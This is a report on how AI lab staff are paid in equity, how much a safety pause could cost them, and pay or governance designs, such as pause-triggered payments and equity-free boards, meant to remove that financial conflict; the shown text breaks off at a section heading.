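# Pay designs meant to leave AI lab staff no worse off if their employer pauses for safety

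## How AI lab staff are paid and what a pause would cost them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pay their staff partly in ownership stakes. The value of those stakes depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and much of that depends on models it has yet to train or release. In this report, a pause means that a company deliberately halts or delays the training, internal use or release of its most capable models for safety reasons. A pause could therefore make the company's employees poorer, including some who test the models for danger and advise on whether to go ahead. Proposals to remove or offset this loss include paying safety staff in cash instead of shares, continuing to pay staff during a pause, making a payment that is triggered by a pause, and insuring staff against one. Designing or judging such a scheme first requires a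 rough estimate of the loss.

### Salary, shares and the rules for selling them

Salary is the smaller part of AI lab staff's pay. OpenAI paid 29 technical staff between $200,000 and $530,000 a year, and Anthropic paid 14 between $300,000 and $690,000, according to 2025 visa filings cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. By autumn 2026, the salary range for staff software engineers at Anthropic was $350,000 to $850,000, the Free Press Journal reports. A pause does not affect salaries unless the company dismisses people or puts them on unpaid leave.

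The rest is equity, which is pay in the form of ownership. It can come as shares, as options (the right to buy shares at a fixed "exercise price"), or as restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares once the employee has met certain conditions. An employer grants equity all at once, but the employee comes to own it gradually, through a process called vesting. An employee who leaves partway through forfeits whatever hasn't vested. Many vesting schedules start with a cliff, an initial period of employment in which nothing vests. OpenAI had a six-month cliff and has told staff that it will drop it, according to *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

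Even vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, because there is no open market for them. From time to time the company may organise a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares. In Anthropic's 2025 offer, people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their holding, to a maximum of $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports, citing the company's filing, that a second offer in April 2026 covered about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in all.

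A stock market listing lets staff sell their shares on an open market, but usually only after a lock-up, a period in which insiders can sell only some of their shares or none. The usual reason, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, is to stop insiders from dumping their stock right after the listing. Anthropic let non-founder staff sell 10% on the first day and a further 35% after its annual results, and most of them must then sell through plans they fix weeks ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. So an employee who hears that the company is pausing usually can't sell their shares the next day.

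### How much staff hold

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. That is about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, links this pay to OpenAI's effort to keep staff whom rivals are trying to hire. The figure covers only one year, and anyone who has been there a few years has probably accumulated a good deal more.

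Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its 5,300 employees had accumulated an estimated $232 billion of equity, or nearly $44 million each. That average depends heavily on whether the total includes the seven co-founders, who each hold around $20 billion. If it does include their combined stake of about $140 billion, the average for everyone else would fall to about $17 million.

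The $232 billion employee figure excludes the founders' shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). Both rely on the same CNBC report, so they are closer to one confirmation than two, but the arithmetic supports them. Mint lists 1.77 billion employee options at an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1 billion RSUs. At $83 a share, the options carry a gain of about $142 billion, and a little under 1.1 billion RSUs supply the remaining $90 billion, without counting the 230 to 240 million shares that each founder owns. The figure also seems to omit shares that staff bought earlier by exercising options, so the true total may be somewhat higher.

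The $44 million figure is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, though. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 staff hold more than $100 million, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. On those numbers, the median employee holds more than $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million, but it counts only vested equity and assumes a lower company valuation, which may explain much of the gap. Both estimates come from models, and Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how its equity is divided among staff.

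Of the $119 billion in paper gains on options at the end of September 2026, about $73 billion, or 61%, had vested. For RSUs, IBTimes UK reports that at the end of June Anthropic had $23.7 billion of cost still to book, and would have booked $2.9 billion if it had listed that day. That suggests staff had earned only about a tenth of their RSUs, which fits with how recently most of them joined. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of today's staff have been there less than two years.

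Staff at Google or Meta would lose less from a pause than staff at a company that only develops AI. Their shares are in a parent company that earns most of its money from advertising, so halting its frontier models would affect only part of the business. Suppose, for illustration, that those models account for a fifth of the parent's value and that a pause reduces the value of that fifth by 40%. The share price would fall 8%, and someone with $9 million in shares would lose $720,000. If the company did nothing else, the same person would lose $3.6 million. The parent's shares are also publicly traded, so staff can generally sell them as they vest and invest the money elsewhere. Some staff could still lose large sums. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an 8% fall would take $16 million off a $200 million package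 in Meta shares.

### The parts of the loss

The pause loss is the amount by which a pause reduces an employee's wealth and expected pay. It has four parts, and the designs differ mostly in which parts they cover.

The most obvious cost of a pause to staff is the fall in value of shares they already own. Shares that have been granted but haven't vested also fall in value, and employees can't sell these and can keep them only by staying. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, says that Anthropic has had very little attrition because staff know what they would give up by leaving (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*). A pause may also stop some shares from vesting. A company that has stopped training models may not need everyone who trains them. People it dismisses lose all their unvested equity, and people on leave may miss vesting for the months they are away.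 Future grants may also shrink.

Put as a formula:

L = d × (V + U) + (1 − d) × F + G

V is the value of vested shares before the pause, U the value of unvested ones, and d the fraction by which the pause lowers the share price. F is the part of U that the employee forfeits, and G is the loss of future grants and other pay. The factor (1 − d) prevents double counting, because the price fall has already reduced the value of the forfeited shares.

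Options fall faster than shares because their exercise price is fixed. The difference is small at Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91, where a 40% drop in the share price from $83 cuts the gain per option by 41%, from $80.09 to $46.89. But an option with an exercise price of $70 would go from a $13 gain to nothing. G can be positive or negative, depending on how the employer sets grants. If it sets them as a number of shares, staff bear the whole fall, which would be $600,000 a year on a yearly grant of OpenAI's average size. If it sets them in dollars, staff get more shares at the low price and gain if the price recovers.

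The third is the hardest to deal with. The right comparison for d is the price the shares would have had without the pause. Nobody can observe that price, so the day-before price is only a stand-in. An employee who can't sell for a year also cares much less about the first week's fall than about the price once they can sell.

### An example employee and an example lab

To compare designs on equal terms it helps to have one set of figures. These are invented, and all amounts are before tax.

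The example employee earns a salary of $400,000, owns $6 million in vested shares and has another $3 million vesting evenly over three years. The company pauses for 12 months and the share price falls by 40%. If the employee stays on full pay and keeps vesting, the loss is $2.4 million on the vested shares and $1.2 million on the unvested ones, a total of $3.6 million, or nine years' salary. If the employee also forfeits the year's vesting, worth $1 million at the old price, the loss rises to $4.2 million. Dismissal at the start of the pause would forfeit all $3 million in unvested shares, and the loss would be $5.4 million. The example leaves out any change in future grants and any salary lost during leave.

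The example lab has 5,000 such employees, including 300 risk evaluators, whose findings or decisions bear on whether a model is safe to train, use or release. A pause would cost the whole staff $18 billion, or $21 billion if they also lost the year's vesting. The risk evaluators' share of that loss would be $1.08 billion, or $1.26 billion with the lost vesting included.

The example employee's $9 million holding is a fifth of Anthropic's average but not far below the median implied by Hill's estimates. Two thirds of it has vested, so the employee has probably been there for a few years. A recent hire with mostly RSUs would depend far more on the vesting schedule. A 40% fall from the listing price would cost Anthropic's staff, excluding founders, about $93 billion in total, so the example lab is small by comparison.

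### How far a pause moves the share price

The 40% is the least certain number in the example, since no one has seen how the market would value a lab during a year-long pause. People generally expect safety delays to hurt the stock price. Around the time of Anthropic's listing, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if staff make safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react".

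On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose in response, gaining $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. A rise of that size would be worth $1.4 million to the example employee.

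It would be a mistake to credit the pause with all of that, or perhaps with any of it. A lot else was going on that day:

- MSCI, which compiles stock indices, was adding Anthropic to its global indices as of that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* puts the freely traded part of the company at only 6%, which makes any large order move the price more.
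- Over the weekend there had been rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.
- Traders were speculating that November revenue had beaten expectations, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).
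- The whole sector was up. A Korean market report by 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, has the Nasdaq index rising 1.45% and Alphabet, Google's parent, 7.4%. It also mentions bargain hunters, who were buying after the previous week's slump.

In that slump, Anthropic's shares fell 34% in under a week, with no pause expected. They opened at $111.50 on their first day, closed the next at $88.30 (MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026)), and touched $73.85 on 25 November. By Friday 27 November they were back at $91.88, up 24% from the low, and Amodei still hadn't announced anything.

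The standard way to isolate the effect of news on a share price is to subtract the move the wider market would have produced anyway. That requires a stable record of how the share follows the market, and Anthropic had been trading for barely a week. On 24 November it fell 6.6% while the Nasdaq fell 1.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). If that ratio of nearly five to one held, the Nasdaq's rise on 30 November would explain about 7 of the 15.9 points. But the day before the 24 November fall, Anthropic lost 1.4% while most of the market rose, so the ratio is close to meaningless.

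The timing within the day is a bit more informative. Nolan says the announcement came before the market opened. The shares opened at $96.71, up about 5%, and Nolan puts the early jump at roughly 7%. Around two thirds of the day's gain came after the opening trades, which seems late for a reaction to news already out and fits better with funds buying towards the close. Even the first 5% includes some reaction to the weekend's rumours. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a second German investor page, concludes that nobody can tell from outside which factor was decisive, and that seems right.

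The episode supports only a fairly narrow conclusion, that a short delay, which Anthropic chose and said no incident had forced, did not produce a visible loss. The company kept selling its existing models throughout. Investors may also have read the delay as a sign of strength, or expected it to win favour with regulators.

None of this applies easily to a 12-month pause. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" on the grounds that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that reasoning, if one lab stopped alone for a year, the pause would last several times as long as its lead, and the damage would probably grow faster than the length of the pause. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a pause that bound every lab at once, because no lab would overtake another.

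One older episode provides even weaker evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, and it still limits the original version to selected partners. Its share price rose from $25.91 in the April tender offer to $83 at the November listing. Quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, which is enough to explain a rise, but holding the model back didn't prevent it. Stavros Gadinis, of Berkeley's law school, pointed out to NPR that Anthropic restricted the model when it felt it was ahead of its competitors. OpenAI has delayed its own listing, so it has no daily share price to examine.

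So the 40% price fall remains an assumption. Each 10 percentage points of the fall costs the example employee $0.9 million and the example lab's staff $4.5 billion.

| Change in share price due to the pause | Employee's loss, vesting continues | Employee's loss, one year's vesting forfeited | 300 risk evaluators, vesting continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16% | gain of $1.4m | gain of $0.3m | gain of $0.43bn |
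| 0% | none | $1.0m | none |
| −10% | $0.9m | $1.8m | $0.27bn |
| −40% | $3.6m | $4.2m | $1.08bn |
| −70% | $6.3m | $6.6m | $1.89bn |

If the share price holds, staff lose only their forfeited vesting, which is a small part of the total loss if the price collapses. If the usual pause turns out to look like Anthropic's in November, staff need protection for their jobs and vesting, and the share price may hardly matter.

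### What it means to leave staff no worse off

An employee is financially indifferent to a pause if they would have the same amount of money whether or not the company paused. For the example employee who keeps vesting, this would take a payment of $3.6 million. A payment of $2 million would leave them $1.6 million worse off, and a payment of $5 million would leave them $1.4 million better off. The larger payment would reward pausing, which creates the opposite problem, because a risk evaluator who would gain from a pause has a reason to find danger.

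An employee could hold $9 million and still be financially indifferent to a pause, so long as the $9 million didn't depend on the decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the trust that can elect most of the company's board, describing it as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". Anthropic also reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, according to the Free Press Journal, citing an Axios report. Hiring people who wouldn't mind that loss is different from making them financially indifferent, because they would still lose the money.

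The definition also covers rises in the share price. If the example lab had promised each employee a flat $3.6 million in the event of a pause, and the price had then risen 15.9%, each would have been $5 million better off, including a $1.4 million gain on their shares. Strict indifference would instead have required them to hand back that gain, and probably few would agree to that. Staff would more readily accept a promise to make up any fall while letting them keep any rise. But when a share can lose a third of its value in a week for unrelated reasons, such a promise is itself worth a lot of money, and staff collect on it only if the company pauses.

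## Checking whether money is what stops staff from backing a pause

Covering what staff lose in a pause is worth the cost only if that loss changes what they say or do. Fully compensating everyone at the example lab would cost $18 billion. The company gets nothing for that money if staff would have backed the pause anyway, or if they oppose it for another reason, such as a belief that a rival would overtake the lab.

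Money could weaken staff support for a pause both before and after it is announced. A risk evaluator who stands to lose $3.6 million from a pause may judge a model to be safer than it is, possibly without noticing. Once a company has announced a pause, its staff can undo it by leaving together or threatening to. Most of the evidence on biased judgement comes from other professions, and most of the evidence on mass departures comes from one week at OpenAI.

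### What a financial stake does to judgement

Auditors are a reasonable comparison because the company whose accounts they check usually pays them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment with 139 full-time auditors from a large accounting firm. Each auditor read five ambiguous cases and judged whether the accounts followed the accounting rules. Half imagined that the audited company had hired them, and the other half that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts, even though nobody's pay depended on the answer.

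An older experiment suggests that much of the bias arises when people read evidence already knowing which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995), pairs of students read the evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a small cash bonus for getting close, and the pair then tried to settle. When students knew their side before reading, plaintiffs predicted about $18,600 more than defendants, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only afterward, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

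So most of the bias seems to enter while people are reading, and a bonus for accuracy didn't remove it, though the bonus was tiny. This suggests that evaluators need to know a pause scheme covers them before they see a model's test results. A promise made afterwards, when the company is already arguing about whether to stop, would probably come too late to change how they read the results.

It's hard to say how much of this carries over to AI labs. The stakes in both experiments were trivial or imaginary, and bias needn't grow in proportion to the money. Safety evidence is often ambiguous, which leaves plenty of room for bias. But many risk evaluators took the job because they were already worried about AI, which could push their judgement the other way. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on evaluators at AI labs.

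Lab leaders have at least thought that pay might matter. TechYes reports, from exhibits in the court case between Sam Altman and Elon Musk, that Altman emailed Musk about setting up the lab that became OpenAI and proposed giving researchers a financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build, which should eliminate some of the conflict". He suggested giving them equity in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Anthropic's interview question about worthless stock suggests a similar worry. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Dario Amodei has said large payouts could make it harder to keep staff who are committed to the mission.

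### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors who still supported the dismissal reversed it and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within a week.

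The staff stood to lose a lot of money if Altman didn't return. They were in the middle of a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close at the start of December. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported that the buyers hadn't yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without him. She also understood that one of the company's investors had helped to draft the petition. Thrive Capital, which led the offer, was going ahead on the assumption that it could get Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

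At least one employee openly cited money as the motive, telling Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", "but millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays the remark, along with a former employee's description of the threat as "sort of a bluff".

The episode is strong evidence that staff can overturn a decision by the board, even though the board formally controls the company. They did it in a few days, and almost none of them had to resign. But it's much weaker evidence of their motives, because 97% of staff signed, which leaves hardly anyone to compare the signatories with. Someone who wanted the share sale to go through would have signed, and so would someone who admired Altman or was angry that the board had barely explained itself. Some staff felt pressure to sign, according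 to Wccftech, and few people would have wanted to be among the 23 who hadn't signed if Altman returned.

Signing didn't require confidence in Altman. Shontell lists Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, among the signatories. She also lists Mira Murati, then a senior executive. Murati's later court testimony revealed concerns about Altman's record on safety, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

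The dispute also wasn't about a pause. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it (Fortune, 2024). Staff who revolt over an unexplained dismissal might accept a pause that their chief executive announces and defends. Or they might revolt more readily, since a long pause could hurt the share price for longer than a change of boss would.

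### Why a pause makes leaving cheaper

The 2023 threat worked partly because the staff had somewhere else to work. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, although Best of AI notes that staff doubted it would match their equity. Salesforce also offered to match researchers' cash and equity, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023).

During a pause, rivals still training models could hire staff away even more easily. Before the pause, the example employee would forfeit $3 million in unvested shares by leaving. After a 40% fall in the share price, those shares are worth $1.8 million, so a rival can offer $1.2 million less and still make up for them. The employee keeps the vested shares either way. One resignation hardly affects the share price, but a few hundred might lower it, and each wave of departures would then give the remaining staff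 another reason to go. As in a bank run, this could happen even if nobody opposed the pause in principle.

Staff who stay have a slower route if they own voting shares. All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders must agree to dissolve the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board. Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to hold back a model. Employees with $232 billion of equity would have an obvious interest in the outcome, though much of that equity is options and RSUs that are not yet shares.

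### Staff who called for caution while holding equity

More recent evidence points the other way. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the risk that AI systems will soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The total soon passed 1,200.

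Many of them had a lot to lose. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed two months after confirming in court that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). Amodei also signed, as did Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who has publicly explained why he accepted equity.

The share of staff who signed at each lab also doesn't fit the idea that money alone explains who signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Google's staff would lose the least from a pause, yet they were the least likely to sign. But Anthropic has recruited heavily among people worried about AI, and its chief executive's name was on the list. Those differences could easily hide an effect of money.

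A bigger problem is that signing the statement put very little equity at risk. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to stop. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it with their employer's approval and keep all their shares.

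In September, some staff went further and urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to six employees in a New York Times report reprinted by The Irish Times. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, so a pause could have cost these workers a lot of money. It's unclear from the report how many workers were involved.

#### Coxon, Thomas and Kokotajlo

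The September appeals followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement. He left over safety after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He gave up his entire grant, whose size he hasn't disclosed, but still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A pause by Anthropic alone might have raised the value of that stake, but the industry-wide slowdown he has since campaigned for would probably lower it.

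Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" to raise the odds of surviving AI by 1%. If someone with the example employee's $9 million meant this literally, they would, at the same rate, accept the $3.6 million pause loss for a gain of 0.4 percentage points. But they would first have to judge whether a particular pause offered that much, and a financial stake can distort such an uncertain estimate, so someone sincere about the sacrifice could still underestimate the danger.

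Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar choice in 2024. He quit OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly, and he refused to sign its exit agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage quoted by Willison, wrote that the agreement banned departing staff from ever criticising the company, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo estimated that his equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, according to Getahun, Altman said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Altman also promised that departing staff who didn't sign would keep their equity, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept what he had been prepared to lose.

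All three are probably unusual, which is partly why their names are known. Employees who privately decide that objecting isn't worth the money don't make the news. The OpenAI clause suggests that such people exist, since threatening to take away equity would have little point if nobody stayed quiet to keep it. If the people who resign are those who care least about the money, the staff left to judge the next model will also care more about it on average.

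### Motives that pay can't reach

Lab staff most readily cite competition as their reason for not stopping. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic when he signed the July statement. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. If they mean it, neither would support a pause by their own company alone, even if paid $3.6 million.

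Many staff also believe in the work and enjoy it. One OpenAI employee said in 2023 that they had all left big corporations "to move fast and build exciting things". Status matters too. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were euphoric at the claim that their model had solved a famous mathematical problem, which they had started on after hearing that Anthropic's model had already solved it. During a year's pause, staff would watch other people get such results. Those who train models could also have a gap in their careers, and their skills would date quickly.

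Colleagues can push staff in either direction. They seem to have pushed some OpenAI staff into signing in 2023. Before Coxon's resignation, many researchers had kept their worries to private group chats, and Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told the New York Times that people had been "very scared" of seeming too alarmist. Even on the July statement, which made a mild request and was signed by senior executives, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

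Fear of dismissal may also stop staff from backing a pause. In 2024 a group of current and former lab employees asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who criticise them over risk, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and treats the dismissals as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent has limits.

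Staff's fear of being dismissed for arguing for a pause is partly financial, because they would also lose their unvested shares. But a payment triggered by a pause wouldn't help someone dismissed for that reason. That person needs protection that applies whether or not the pause happens.

Curi's report also suggests that the best-paid staff may not be the most compromised. Researchers, some with packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. They are very hard to replace, which makes speaking up safer for them, and they may already have enough money that losing a large part of it wouldn't change how they live. Losing a far smaller sum could matter more to a newer employee whose only wealth is unvested stock.

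### How to find out at a particular lab

A lab could learn a good deal about its own staff before spending billions on them:

- It could ask staff anonymously whether they would support a 12-month pause, and randomly vary the conditions. One group would get the question as things stand. For the others, the company would cover the pause loss, guarantee their jobs, or pause only if every rival did too. If covering the loss barely changes the answers but a pause by every rival changes them a lot, the money is better spent elsewhere. People are poor at spotting their own bias, so a survey is more useful for predicting departures than for checking evaluators' judgement.
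- It could introduce protection in stages, covering a randomly chosen half of its risk evaluators first, and have all of them rate the same test results independently. With 150 people in each half, the lab would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points in how many recommend delay, if around half of the unprotected group do. It would often miss a smaller one.
- It could look at the dates on which money becomes available. If staff who had just passed the two-year mark for Anthropic's 2025 tender offer raised more safety objections afterwards than those just short of it, that would point to money. So would a cluster of resignations over safety shortly after vesting dates. Coxon's would count against it.
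- It could check what happened to past recommendations. If evaluators have repeatedly advised delay and executives have overruled them, the evaluators' pay isn't the obstacle, and the executives' might be.
- In an actual pause, it could record where leavers go and on what terms. Those who take a pay cut to keep training models elsewhere probably didn't leave for the money. Anthropic's six-week delay was a poor test of this, because the shares rose.

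A fair comparison would be between staff who joined at about the same time, in similar jobs, but who hold different amounts of equity because of the terms they were hired on. Comparing all staff by how much equity they hold would be misleading, because people who joined early tend to hold the most. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they might support a pause more than newer colleagues do even if their equity made them less inclined to.

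## Deciding whom to protect and what counts as a pause

Before a lab chooses how to pay staff for a pause, it has to decide which staff to cover and which events count. At the example lab, fully covering a 12-month pause would cost $1.08 billion for the risk evaluators alone, or $18 billion for all staff. If the lab defines a pause too loosely, it could owe either sum after a short delay that cost staff nothing.

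### Whom to cover

The case for covering someone depends on how much they influence the decision whether to pause, how much they would lose in a pause, and whether they could defeat it by leaving.

Risk evaluators are the clearest case. They rarely make the final decision, but executives rely on what they find. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If evaluators leave during a pause, the company can still keep a model untrained, but it has fewer people to judge whether the problem has been fixed. Evaluators may also be under heavy strain by then. One OpenAI employee who works on the safety of AI agents wrote that the past few months had been "hell" for the safety team and that he had missed his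 sister's wedding, etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports.

Job titles are a poor guide to who is a risk evaluator, especially once a pause has begun. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If joining a safety team brought pay protection, some people might transfer for the money. It would be safer to protect people on a list of those who write, review or approve risk assessments, updated on fixed dates.

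Most technical staff have little individual say over a pause, but together they can defeat one by leaving, as the 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests. If half of the example lab's employees are technical, fully compensating them would cost $9 billion, and much of that would go to people who would have stayed anyway. Some staff might even leave if the lab didn't pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused some work in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. For most technical staff, protecting jobs and vesting is probably a better use of money than covering the whole fall in the share price. Covering sales and finance staff would be just as fair, but it does less for safety.

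Executives have the most influence and often the most to lose. A 40% fall would cost each of Anthropic's seven co-founders about $8 billion, or $56 billion in total, which is three times the loss of the example lab's entire staff. Shareholders seem unlikely to agree to cover that. Executives who decide when to pause also shouldn't be paid for pausing. The alternative is to give the decision to people with no money at stake, such as a board whose members hold no equity.

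### A board without equity

Tyre (2026), in *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, proposes giving the power to call a pause to a board, or a similar body, instead of the executives. Its members would own no equity, understand how AI could cause a catastrophe, and have the technical skill to evaluate the newest models. The company would tell employees when they joined that its default plan was to pause at some point, and that their equity "might tank" when it did. The leadership would also keep publishing its current, explicitly non-binding thinking on how to recognise dangerous capabilities.

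This would cost very little compared with compensating executives, and nobody would have to estimate their losses. It would also fix a weakness that Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI, describes in *Principles for the AGI Race*. The chief executive had the main say on whether a model was safe enough to release, and could override the group that advised him on safety. OpenAI could fire a member of that group who dissented, then press them to stay silent by threatening their vested equity, a threat it later withdrew. Saunders argues that such decisions should, at a minimum, involve people without a conflict of interest.

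Removing equity doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Saunders also thinks that people who have spent a lot of time building something, and making it safe, can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. That would count against many of the people who know the subject best. Other people hold shares in a former employer, and a director of one lab who owned shares in a rival might gain from a pause. Tyre's rule covers only equity in the company itself, so it would need to be extended to competitors. Staff who hold equity could also force a board without equity to back down, as OpenAI's staff forced theirs to.

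Anthropic has part of this arrangement. A trust can elect most of its board, and the trust's financially disinterested trustees are also meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. But that standard applies to the trustees, and the board includes Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the co-founders' company also has a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees would pass Tyre's test on money but might fail his test on knowledge.

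### A sample definition

The trigger has to settle which activity stops, for how long and for what reason, who declares the pause and who verifies it, and when it ends. A first draft might read:

> A pause is a period of at least 30 consecutive days in which the company stops or holds back the planned training, internal use or general release of a frontier model, mainly to reduce the risk of harm from its models. It ends when the company goes ahead with that model or a replacement. Executives or the board may declare a pause, and staff may claim that one has begun. An outside auditor confirms the dates and the reason.

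A frontier model here means one more capable than any the company has released. Giving a model to a few selected partners doesn't count as "general release", so it doesn't end the pause. It doesn't matter what the company calls the event.

The definition gives a clear answer in only two of the four main cases from 2026:

| Event | What stopped | How long | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, with one large run on hold for longer | No |
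| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | About eight weeks at most | Only if it lasted into late October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | 17 to 47 days until a replacement | Only if the planned launch was by 18 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Yes |

### OpenAI's three cases

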